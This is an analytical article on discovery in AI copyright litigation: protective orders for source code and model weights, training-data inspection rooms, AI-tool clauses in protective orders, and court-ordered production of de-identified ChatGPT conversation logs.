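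The authors' order addresses part of the complaint. The machine must be powerful enough for professional work, and the reviewer can ask the producing party, on a week's notice, to install licensed analysis software. The producing party may not unreasonably refuse. An expert could perhaps request an AI model that runs entirely on the standalone machine, which would provide modern tools without connecting the machine to anything. The limit of three experts is harder to work around, although the order appears not to count an expert's support staff separately.

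Judges add some restrictions and reject others. According to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013), the court in a 2013 suit against Apple added rules that banned phones and required reviewers to work on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. It also refused to let the plaintiff make electronic copies. In *Kadrey*, Meta wanted to limit the plaintiffs to five paper copies and make them ask for more. Judge Hixson refused, partly because the requests could have involved Meta in the plaintiffs' work with their own experts.

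### Whether weights count as source code

Neither document mentions model weights, so their treatment depends on how each document defines source code. The two definitions are nearly identical. They cover computer code, along with related comments, revision histories, formulas, engineering specifications and schematics that define the algorithms or structure of software or hardware, or describe them in detail.

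A developer would argue that weights are part of a formula. A model's architecture is in effect an equation with billions of missing values, which the weights supply. Nothing else in the company's files determines so exactly what the software will do. A plaintiff could answer that programmers write code, while weights come out of a training process and the computer loads them as data. The plaintiff has a better argument based on the words "algorithms or structure", since two checkpoints from the same training run normally have the same algorithm and structure and differ only in their numbers.

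A dispute between visual artists and the makers of image generators suggests how judges might decide whether weights count as source code. The artists proposed defining source code as human-readable instructions, which would have excluded weights. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), a magistrate judge instead adopted the model order's definition, because the material surrounding code can be as sensitive as the code itself. A developer could extend that reasoning to weights. But the judge separately told the parties to discuss how the defendants should produce "Model Data", if at all, given its size, structure and format, which suggests that the source code rules had not already settled the matter.

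Lawyers in other AI cases also name the categories they care about. The authors' order leaves training data to a separate protocol. In the *Bartz* suit against Anthropic, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) lists "Training Data" and "Source Code" separately. If such a list omitted weights, a judge could reasonably conclude that the parties had not meant to include them.

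On balance, the text is too uncertain for a developer to rely on. If a developer lost the argument and its weights fell outside the source code tier, they would probably count as AEO material, which doesn't have to be kept on a standalone computer or in a secured room and can be sent over a network. The plaintiffs' law firm could then receive a working copy and keep it on its own servers. A developer can avoid this by having the definition mention weights or by negotiating separate terms for them. Dow Jones and Perplexity negotiated separate terms for code in their *Stipulated Source Code Protocol* (2026), which supplements their existing protective order. If the other side refuses, the developer can ask the judge to impose terms under Rule 26(c).

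### How little the orders require of computers

Both orders have detailed rules about who may see the material and where, but hardly any about computer security. The model order tells the receiving party to store protected material "in a secure manner" so that only authorized people have access. Its only technical suggestion, in a footnote, is that it may be appropriate in some circumstances to require password protection for electronic files. The authors' order requires everyone with access to take "all due precautions" against unauthorized disclosure. Neither order mentions encryption, multi-factor login or security updates. The authors' order lets a lawyer send source code to a deposition by courier on a memory stick, without requiring her to encrypt it.

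The authors' order has a data breach clause, but it covers only information such as Social Security numbers, bank details and passwords. If hackers stole a novelist's Social Security number from a law firm, the firm would have to tell the producing party immediately and help fix the problem, but the clause would not apply if they stole OpenAI's design documents. The order also has a general duty to report unauthorized disclosures, but it applies to recipients who learn that they have disclosed something, so it does not clearly cover theft.

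Vendors are another weak point. An expert has to pass the vetting procedure, but a company that stores and organizes the lawyers' files only has to sign an undertaking. Both documents also let lawyers keep archival copies of expert reports and expert work product after the case ends, even if these contain protected material. That is sensible for reports, but an expert who had trained a checkpoint further as part of a test might argue that the altered copy was work product. An order covering weights should therefore exclude such copies from the archival exception.

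These thin security terms are partly justified. Protective orders developed around paper documents and the risk that a person would talk. If courts demanded the security of an AI laboratory, small plaintiffs' firms might not be able to afford it, and some plaintiffs could lose access to the evidence. But for a checkpoint, "all due precautions" gives a judge very little to enforce before a leak.

A developer can ask for more protection, and it will do better with a narrow request supported by evidence. In *Kadrey*, Meta wanted to keep all protected material inside the United States. Judge Hixson refused because the ban would have covered every document with even the lowest confidentiality label, but he said he might accept a geographic limit for a narrow class of material that posed genuine security risks. Weights are an obvious candidate. A general fear of the opponent is unlikely to suffice.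 *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (Royka and Zuziak, 2025) describes how the memory chip maker Micron tried to overturn an order to produce source code in its litigation with Yangtze Memory, a Chinese state-owned rival. Micron suspected that the code would leak through Yangtze's lawyers, but the Federal Circuit left the order in place.

The model order also has an optional clause on export controls, the laws that restrict sending certain technology abroad. Under these laws, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The clause makes the producing party responsible for identifying controlled data and the receiving party responsible for complying with the law. The authors' order has no such clause. It could be useful in a case over weights because both sides would have to establish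 each expert's nationality before anyone opened the file. It adds nothing if the law does not control the model.

### AI tools that read the evidence

Lawyers increasingly use AI to search and summarize an opponent's documents, and an online tool sends those documents to the company that runs it. In 2026 several judges had to decide whether protective orders should restrict this.

In *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), an employment discrimination case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, the plaintiff represented himself with help from AI. His former employer wanted to know which tool he was using and asked for a clause limiting such tools. Morgan proposed a looser clause that would have allowed any secure, closed system whose provider did not train on his uploads. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell rejected both drafts and wrote her own. Her clause bars anyone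 from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider to train on it, or to share it with others except where the service depends on sharing it. The contract must also let the user have the information deleted. Morgan had to name any tool he had already used for the employer's confidential information. Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* calls the clause one of the first detailed provisions of its kind.

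Braswell acknowledged that her clause would rule out most free and cheap AI tools for confidential material, and that this would hurt people without lawyers. She warned the parties not to label too much as confidential, since each label now also determined whether Morgan could use his software on that document.

A federal court in Kansas went further five days earlier, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a suit by residents living near a chemical plant. According to *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* (Boehning and Toal, 2026), the existing order limited the parties to secure, private AI tools for confidential documents, and the defendants wanted to extend that limit to everything produced in discovery. The residents objected that this would raise their costs and restrict their speech to address a speculative risk. The court sided with the defendants,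 noting that the residents had no figures on cost and that the industry was part of the country's critical infrastructure. It also expected companies to produce more documents, with fewer redactions, if they did not have to worry about the documents being put into public chatbots.

That last argument is persuasive, but the court's technical premise was too broad. The court accepted that nobody can realistically retrieve data from a public AI tool because the tool keeps learning from it. That may be true once a company has trained a model on a document, but a provider that has only stored a conversation can delete it. Braswell's clause addresses both cases by banning training and requiring a right to deletion, so it is the better template for other courts.

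In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang declined to add an AI clause to the Northern District's model order in *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of 28 cases about harm from video games. He reasoned that the standing order for his cases already dealt with AI. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* points out that this is circular, because the standing order tells lawyers who use AI to obey the protective order, and the defendants had asked for the clause because the protective order did not mention AI. Michael Berman, an e-discovery lawyer, adds in EDRM (2026) that the standing order seems to concern court filings rather than the review of an opponent's documents. Kang left the defendants free to ask again in the next phase of discovery.

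Berman thinks such clauses are becoming standard and lists recent examples from federal courts in New York, Nevada and Michigan. He also cites an Illinois criminal case, *U.S. v. Hoskins*. The order there forbids the defense to use any AI tool on the evidence without notifying the government and getting an acknowledgment. The defense must describe the tool and certify that it does not train on the material.

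The authors' order predates these rulings and has no AI clause, which is surprising in a lawsuit about AI training. If a writer's lawyer put OpenAI's AEO documents into Google's chatbot, she would be giving them to a company that the order defines as a direct competitor. Even without an AI clause, she would probably be violating the order, because it lists everyone who may receive AEO material and Google is not on the list. But Google might qualify as a vendor by signing the non-disclosure agreement, since the competitor test applies only to experts.

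### The courts' own filing system

Protected material also leaves the lawyers' hands when they file it with the court, usually through the federal courts' electronic filing system. Intruders have broken into that system more than once. In January 2021, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts announced an apparent compromise of the system after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers had tampered with widely used network management software. It warned that sealed filings were at particular risk. In August 2025, it disclosed "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" on the system and said that courts were tightening controls on sensitive documents.

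The main safeguard, which dates from 2021, is that courts accept "highly sensitive documents" on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive and keep them on a standalone computer instead of uploading them. Many district courts note in their orders that most sealed filings do not qualify. Their examples of documents that do include a private company's source code or highly exploitable trade secrets, if disclosure could have significant national or international repercussions. Detailed documentation of a frontier model's design might well meet that description, but the developer would ordinarily have to persuade the judge.

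Without such an order, a sealed filing goes into the court's ordinary filing system. The authors' order forbids lawyers to send source code over any network, except in court papers they must file electronically. So an excerpt that an expert could read only on a disconnected machine, and that a courier had to carry to the lawyer's office, could end up on a system that hackers have breached.

Lawyers can also expose secrets in court filings. According to Law360's *Mallet Wins Injunction On Release Of Baking Product Secrets*, a federal judge ordered a competitor of the baking products company Mallet to pay $11.4 million in legal bills after the competitor exposed copied material in public court documents. The judge later permanently barred the competitor from accessing or disclosing Mallet's trade secrets.

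## Inspection rooms for training data

A lawyer can take fifty printed pages of source code out of a secured room, but training data is far too big for that. In a November 2024 letter to the court, written jointly with The New York Times and Daily News, OpenAI put the data at issue at several hundred terabytes. One terabyte holds the plain text of about a million books. Developers in several copyright cases have therefore kept the data on their own machines and invited the plaintiffs to search it there, as Rule 34 allows.

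The two sides write the rules for these visits in an inspection protocol and usually ask the judge to sign it. For example, on October 4, 2024, Magistrate Judge Wang approved OpenAI's agreement with the *Times*, the *Daily News* and several of its sister papers as a *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024).

### A visit to OpenAI's data

A lawyer and a data expert who want to find out how many of a newspaper's articles OpenAI used must give five days' notice of the inspection. They must also give OpenAI each visitor's name at least five business days before that person's first visit. Every visitor must qualify to see AEO material and have signed the non-disclosure agreement. The authors' order often lets a consultant stay anonymous, but not when the consultant visits the inspection room.

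The visit takes place at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or at another secure location that OpenAI chooses, between 8:30 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a business day. Visitors show government photo identification, sign a log with their arrival and departure times, and leave their devices outside, as they would to read source code.

The room has a secured laptop that, unlike the source code machine, is networked to a host computer holding the data. OpenAI supplies the data as kept in the ordinary course of business, so it does not have to sort the data by publisher or date. Visitors receive a README file beforehand that lists the datasets and briefly explains their layout and how to search them. Someone is on site to help with technical problems.

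The laptop must have tools sufficient to view and search the data. The expert can request other software on much the same terms as for source code, and can ask to load the newspaper's own articles for comparison. If given notice, OpenAI must make a reasonable effort to keep the data accessible around the clock, so that a long search can run overnight.

The expert types notes on a separate computer. She may not copy training data into them, but she may record file names and statistics such as the number of hits or a match score. Those figures may be most of what a newspaper plaintiff needs, since it already has the text of its own articles. The notes must be unencrypted and carry the AEO label.

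To take out any of the data itself, the expert makes a print request, much as for source code, except that OpenAI sends the lawyers an electronic copy instead of paper. OpenAI has seven business days to send the copy or object. The two sides then have three business days to discuss an objection, and if they cannot agree, the newspapers can go to the judge. There is no fixed page limit, but the newspapers may request only "reasonable and limited portions" for court papers and expert reports.

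As with source code, OpenAI may watch the visitors only from outside the room. It must also provide an unmonitored break room with internet access. Neither rule expressly covers what OpenAI can learn from the host computer, which it runs. Searches usually leave traces in system logs, and they reveal which evidence the newspapers think matters. The protocol preserves the legal protection for notes that the lawyers save temporarily on the secured computer, but it does not mention their searches.

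### Anthropic's and Microsoft's versions

Anthropic and Microsoft later agreed to similar rooms. The *Joint Stipulation* (2025) in *Bartz* covers source code as well as training data. Microsoft's protocol, a second *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), governs visits by the same newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. It repeats most of OpenAI's terms word for word, including a reference to installing software on the "Source Code Computers" that is probably left over from an older order about code.

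Judge Wang approved Microsoft's version on March 20, 2025. The *Bartz* document, filed that February, is an unsigned proposed order, so on its own it shows only what the two sides were willing to accept.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Data used to train the relevant models | Training data and source code | Data used in post-training only |
| Label | AEO | Separate labels for training data and source code | AEO |
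| Software supplied | "Sufficient" tools | Python 3.9 and four named packages | "Sufficient" tools |
| Requests for other software | Seven days ahead | Five days ahead | Seven days ahead |
| Overnight searches | Reasonable effort, with notice | No specific provision | Reasonable effort, with notice |
| Match scores in notes | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned | Expressly allowed |
| Reply to a print request | Seven business days | Five business days | Seven business days |
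| Copies for use elsewhere | Only through print requests | Also by agreement, case by case | Only through print requests |

Visitors can insist on the packages Anthropic lists, whereas two experts could argue for weeks about what counts as a sufficient tool. The four packages (pandas, numpy, scikit-learn and nltk) are free, general-purpose software for handling tables, numbers, statistics and language. They would be enough for exploring a sample, but an expert searching a very large collection would soon need to ask for more. The *Bartz* document also allows scripts that automatically select passages for printing, and it expressly bars Anthropic's lawyers from reviewing the visitors' notes. OpenAI's protocol has no express bar of this kind.

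The omission of match scores could matter. The *Bartz* visitors may note which files and categories of files they found, but Anthropic could argue that a score calculated from the text reveals something about it. A plaintiff's lawyer should ask for OpenAI's wording.

Microsoft's room is the narrowest because the protocol limits its training data to data used in post-training, the later stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a vast body of text. Microsoft says it took no part in any other stage. The plaintiffs reserved the right to challenge that claim, but unless they succeed, the room will contain only post-training data.

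### Crashes and an erased machine

The newspapers booked their first inspection two business days after Judge Wang approved OpenAI's protocol. By November 1, 2024, their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room. In the joint letter, they complained that they had lost many hours of access to nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week alone, and that OpenAI had shut down searches. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had installed other software late or incorrectly. They had found millions of their works in the data but did not know how many they had missed.

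OpenAI blamed the newspapers' consultants, who had apparently overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches. It said the disruptions stopped once the consultants learned to manage the machine's resources with its guidance, and that several other groups of plaintiffs had inspected the data smoothly. It also complained of hundreds of requests for irrelevant software, including some programs that did not exist. It said it had built a powerful machine for the inspections and had offered much the same protocol months earlier.

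Both accounts could be true. Reading 300 terabytes once at one gigabyte per second takes about three and a half days, and the newspapers claimed rights in nearly 20 million works. An expert who searched for the articles one at a time would never finish, and one who searched for thousands at once could easily bring the system down. The developer's engineers would know which methods their storage could handle. OpenAI based its diagnosis on its own investigation as well as on what the consultants reported, which suggests how much the operator of the host can learn about an inspection.

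OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines. Austin (2024) reports on the blog eDiscovery Today that the newspapers' team said it had spent more than 150 hours searching since November 1. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but the newspapers said the folder structure and file names were permanently lost, so they could no longer use the results to trace where OpenAI had used their articles. In a letter to the court quoted by MediaPost, they added that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional.

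OpenAI gives a different account on its website, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the *Times* asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the *Times* was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the *Times* only had to run the searches again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work at significant cost.

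The two sides agree that the folder structure disappeared but disagree about whose fault it was and how much it mattered. The protocol made the loss worse whoever was at fault. The visitors could take away results containing training data only through print requests, so the only full copy of their work was on a machine that OpenAI administered. The protocol did not require OpenAI to back it up. A clause requiring daily backups, and the visitors' written approval of any change to their machine, would have been a small burden.

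### When a judge orders a copy

In *Tremblay*, the California suit in which authors sought the English Colang dataset, the parties had also agreed on inspection rules. According to Debevoise, by January 2025 OpenAI had produced two datasets, LibGen 1 and 2, that allegedly contained pirated copies of the plaintiffs' books. Magistrate Judge Illman then ordered it to produce all of English Colang in its original format. A Bloomberg Law reporter's account of the hearing, relayed in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over "English Colang Dataset" to book authors* (2025), suggested that the dataset was difficult to navigate under the agreed rules. If that influenced the judge, a developer that makes its inspection room hard to use is more likely to have to hand over a copy.

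The judge ordered the sealed security protocol to address OpenAI's objection that a copy would sit on a less secure system, and also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications under seal. Sealing the protocol hides the security measures the plaintiffs' lawyers use from attackers, but it also prevents other judges from borrowing one of the few sets of rules that a court has required for guarding a large, valuable AI file outside the developer's premises.

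In *Kadrey*, the court refused to make Meta produce its raw data because of the size, but ordered it to produce more of the datasets it had used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The court reasoned that copyrighted works could have passed into those datasets from others, and that the plaintiffs were entitled to find out. So in both cases the plaintiffs got the data from which the model had learned. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs did not get evidence of what Meta had collected and then discarded. That evidence can also matter, because a company that downloads a pirated book has made a copy even if a filter later removes the book.

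Some developers have given plaintiffs more access than an inspection room would, as Anthropic did with its pirated book datasets and Midjourney did with its training data. The studios suing Midjourney will be able to choose their own software and search at any hour, but the data's security will depend on their lawyers' cloud account.

A developer can list its training data more easily than it can set up an inspection room or hand over a copy, but such a list is easier to doubt. In a copyright case over magazines, Meta disclosed only nine issues from a 17-year period. A federal judge in California said at a hearing that this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

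Plaintiffs also cannot use an inspection room to examine data that the company has deleted. In a letter to Judge Wang, OpenAI (2025) said it had removed two book datasets, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, a year before any plaintiff sued over its use of books. It said it had since recovered the versions used to train GPT-3. The plaintiffs suspect that this account is incomplete, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal communications about the deleted datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Attys Must Share Internal Comms In Copyright MDL*.

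### Whether OpenAI could search the data all along

Judge Wang ordered the New York room after OpenAI's lawyers told her at a hearing on September 12, 2024, that the company did not currently have tools to search the datasets efficiently and that the work would take either side a very long time. She asked why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to do the searching, but agreed to the arrangement. This account comes from the memorandum seeking sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that now includes other publishers, filed on July 9, 2026.

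The memorandum accuses OpenAI of misleading the court. It relies on the April 2026 testimony of Vincent Monaco, an employee OpenAI had designated to speak for the company, although the public version redacts much of that testimony. By the publishers' account, OpenAI had built tools to search its training datasets for their content as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe, which also produced a filter that could stop ChatGPT from reciting copyrighted text. The publishers say that OpenAI trimmed some of the resulting datasets to keep the *Times* passages that a model was likely to recite. They received results from these searches in June 2025, nine months after the hearing.

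Ian Crosby, the lead lawyer for the *Times*, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had lied to the court and the public. The publishers want reimbursement for the time their lawyers and experts spent in the inspection room. The heavier sanctions they seek, including findings that would bind the jury, concern ChatGPT's output logs.

OpenAI responded in August 2026 that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also accused the publishers of mischaracterizing events and treating routine practices as misconduct (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). In earlier disputes about Giraffe, mostly over output logs, OpenAI had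 argued that one of the tools did not do what the publishers were asking for, and that the project's analysis answered a different but closely related question.

That defense may have some merit, because a tool that finds the passages a model is likely to reproduce does not list every article in the data, and OpenAI had told the judge only that it lacked tools to search "efficiently". But she was deciding which side should search the data, and a company that had already searched it for the same newspaper's articles should have told her. If the publishers have described the testimony fairly, OpenAI's answer in September 2024 was at best incomplete.

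Judge Wang also found that the objections by OpenAI's lawyers at Monaco's first deposition, and the answers that resulted, "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. But she declined, for the time being, to make OpenAI produce or list the evaluations it had run since the lawsuits began.

In July she told the parties to propose a schedule for the remaining briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December. In its September *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI asked the court to decide the publishers' cases without a trial.

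The sanctions dispute also showed how easily material can go unnoticed in an inspection room. In May 2026, the publishers asked about a dataset of 78 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had long resisted producing. OpenAI replied that the dataset had been available on the training data machine since April 2025. The publishers argue that OpenAI either put it there without realizing or buried it. Their experts had evidently not recognized it in more than a year, and the brief descriptions in a README file were little help.

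Before approving an inspection room, a judge could require the developer to state under oath what search tools it has, including any built for other purposes, and which searches of the data it has already run. OpenAI could have done this in a few pages in 2024, which might have spared the newspapers much of their time in San Francisco or shown that the existing tools were inadequate.

### Searches by the developer

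The developer could instead run the searches itself. The data then never leaves its servers, no one has to travel to San Francisco, and engineers who know the system do the work. In October 2024, OpenAI offered to run some of the newspapers' better-defined searches, but said they never sent the information it needed. After the erasure, the newspapers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. By their account, negotiating the searches then took three months.

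The plaintiffs had also asked for an order requiring OpenAI to admit which of their works it had used to train each model. OpenAI calculated that the requests amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. A random sample would be more manageable. If a developer searched its training data for 2,000 randomly chosen articles and found 90% of them, the share for the whole collection would very probably be within about 1.5 percentage points of 90%. But a sample cannot identify every copied work, and plaintiffs may need a full list because copyright law allows damages for each work infringed.

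Plaintiffs have reason to distrust results from a search they do not control, a point Data Privacy and Security Insider makes in discussing a ruling on ChatGPT logs. The court upheld an order to produce a full sample, although OpenAI had proposed a narrower alternative. If one party controls the tools, the index and the rules for what counts as a match, the other cannot check that the results are complete. For example, a developer that requires 50 identical consecutive words for a match could miss an article that its own software had broken up by stripping out captions and bylines.

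The plaintiffs could keep some control by writing the matching rules and testing them. Their expert would spend a few days in the room finding several hundred of the newspaper's articles by hand, without telling the developer which ones. If the developer's search then missed many of those articles, the judge would have good reason to reject the results.

### Fingerprints instead of text

The parties could also compare hashes of their texts. A hash function turns any passage into a short string of characters. The same passage always produces the same string, and nobody can reconstruct a long passage from the string alone. The developer could hash every overlapping run of 20 words in its documents and list the results. The newspaper would do the same with its articles, and any hash on both lists would mark a run of words that appears in both collections. A court could let the developer's list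 leave the building because it would contain no readable text.

The list would take up more space than the text itself, because a new run starts at every word and each run needs an eight-byte hash. To shorten it, the two sides could agree on a rule that keeps about one hash in a hundred. An 800-word article has 781 runs, so the rule would keep about eight of its hashes, and fewer than one such article in a thousand would have none left.

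Changing one word changes the hash of every run that contains it (up to 20 runs), so a heavily edited copy could go undetected. Shorter runs would catch more edited copies but would also match common phrases. The two sides would have to standardize spacing, punctuation and capitalization in the same way, or identical articles would fail to match.

The list could also reveal which sources the developer used, which is often what developers most want to hide. Anyone who held it could hash a book or a website and check for a match. The developer could mix a secret key into every hash and give the key only to a neutral expert, who would hash the newspapers' articles and report the matches. That would stop the plaintiffs from testing texts unrelated to their claims.

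The newspapers would still depend on the developer to list all of its data. To check, their expert could pick random documents from the secured laptop, and the neutral expert could confirm that the list included those documents' hashes. The newspapers' expert would still have to visit the room and sign the log, but perhaps for two days instead of several weeks.

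## Chat logs and the privacy of people outside the case

A developer that gives its training data to a newspaper suing it exposes its own secrets. Its output logs also contain private information about people who have no part in the lawsuit, such as users who asked ChatGPT about a rash, a visa or a divorce.

A stolen checkpoint does damage when somebody runs it, but a conversation can hurt the user who wrote it as soon as the wrong person reads it. A review room that prevents copying therefore does not protect users from the reviewers, who can remember what they read.

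Chatbot users can do little to keep their own logs private. Only a party or someone who has received a discovery demand can apply for protection under Rule 26(c), and the demand for logs goes to the developer. Fox could ask the *Kadrey* judge to protect its license because Fox knew what Meta had produced, but ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI, which had its own reasons for keeping the logs from its opponents.

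### An order to stop deleting

The publishers suing OpenAI in New York first complained about conversations the company had not kept. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the deleted chats. OpenAI was reluctant, citing privacy laws that let users have their data deleted. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep any of these chats without an order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she directed it to "preserve and segregate" all the logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider.

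The order rested on a guess that readers who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversations afterwards, so that the surviving logs would understate the copying. People also delete chats out of embarrassment or tidiness, so Wang asked the parties for a way to test the guess. OpenAI's *Proposed Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) would have required two random samples of five million records each, one including deleted and temporary chats and one excluding them. OpenAI would then have counted how often the publishers' names, web addresses and the word "paywall" appeared in users' prompts in each sample.

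Under this plan, the publishers would have seen only the counts. According to OpenAI, Wang had said at a hearing that she was "absolutely not" interested in giving the publishers the preserved data itself. The publishers' later filings refer to sampling that the court ordered, but the results are redacted in the public version.

OpenAI called the order to keep deleted chats an "unprecedented" privacy violation, Law360 reported in May 2025. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the cases, left the order in place on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete evidence of infringement.

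The two sides agreed to end the duty. Their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, released OpenAI from saving newly deleted chats as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the publishers had named. Most of these are obscure news sites, and the publishers presumably suspect them of using ChatGPT to rewrite articles.

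### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers had been asking for logs related to their content since May 2024. OpenAI compresses old conversations and stores them offline, where they can be searched only by a few details such as date, so it said the parties would have to unpack a sample. OpenAI (2025) says in its December 2025 objection to the production orders that the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and that it offered up to 20 million. The publishers asked the judge for 120 million, then accepted 20 million. They say they reserved the right to ask for more.

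The sample size mattered because relevant conversations are rare. In arguing for a larger sample, the publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were connected to their works. At those rates, 20 million conversations would contain about 200 to 1,200 relevant ones. At the lower rate, chance alone would make the estimated frequency of such conversations uncertain by about 14% in either direction. A sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200 relevant conversations at that rate, reducing the uncertainty to less than 6%. The smaller sample can show whether reproduction is rare, but is less useful for measuring differences between kinds of users or versions of ChatGPT.

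In August 2025 the publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of dates and other details that OpenAI had given them. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business, education and API customers. Each log is a whole conversation, so the sample could contain up to 80 million exchanges.

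The publishers believed that OpenAI had promised them the sample, but OpenAI said it had promised a pool that both sides would search for relevant conversations. In October the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

### Why the judges ordered all of it

OpenAI proposed to search the sample for agreed keywords and for n-grams, runs of consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles. It would hand over only the conversations that matched. To show how people use ChatGPT in general, it would provide the results of classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type without anyone reading them. The publishers estimated that this proposal would have kept more than 99.99% of the conversations private.

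News Plaintiffs (2025) called the concern for users "a pretext" in a letter to the judge. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' only objection to the search plan was a vague worry about revealing their lawyers' strategy. But the plaintiffs could not have checked what OpenAI missed, which was a better reason to resist the plan. Plaintiffs have the same concern when a developer searches its own training data.

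In a two-page order on November 7, 2025, Wang granted the publishers' request. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and its own "exhaustive" removal of identifying details were insufficient. She also cited the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, in which a California judge had ordered production of a whole sample of five million records. OpenAI fairly objected to the comparison, answering that Anthropic had offered the full sample voluntarily, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for all of it.

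In December, Wang gave fuller reasons for refusing to reconsider. Conversations that reproduced an article were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's defense. The relevance dispute centers on the second group. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair partly because people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to them, and that argument makes users' ordinary conversations evidence. OpenAI could have given up the argument in exchange for a narrower production, but doing so might have seriously weakened its defense.

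On privacy, OpenAI relied mainly on *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the Second Circuit set aside an order to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations. The court held that the trial judge should first have limited the disclosure to relevant calls, and that a protective order was not enough because it would not prevent the initial disclosure to the other side. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the *Times* hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The newspaper had claimed a reporters' privilege over those chats. Ordinary users cannot claim that privilege, though their chats may be just as sensitive.

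Judge Stein affirmed the orders on January 5, 2026, finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard is deferential, so he did not have to decide whether he would have issued the same orders. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

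Stein distinguished the wiretap case because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* quotes him. The cases do differ in that way, since the people on Rajaratnam's calls did not know they were being recorded. But a person who tells a company something has not agreed to tell the company's opponents, and Stein gave little weight to that difference. He also wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. Rule 26(b)(2)(C) does require judges to limit discovery that a party can get from a less burdensome source. The search plan was arguably not such a source, because the other side could not check the classifier from its summary.

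OpenAI's argument about reducing the sample is hard to rebut. Cutting billions of conversations to 20 million makes any given user much less likely to appear in the sample, but it doesn't protect the users who do. Their privacy depended entirely on the other two safeguards. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it, which gave a second set of lawyers and experts access to them.

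### Nineteen billion redactions

De-identification means removing details that could show who wrote a record. OpenAI's engineers first had to retrieve and decompress the conversations, then run them through software that finds and masks those details. Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness, told the court in August 2025 that he had never run anything close to 20 million records through it. He expected the job to take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. In November, the company objected that the publishers were demanding the logs before the work was complete. OpenAI (2025) told Wang that producing them early would "drastically exacerbate the privacy risk".

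The company also warned her that the process would leave in some private material. The process targeted names, contact information and numeric identifiers. OpenAI's witnesses swore that it would not remove private details that identified no one, such as a trading strategy or a medical history.

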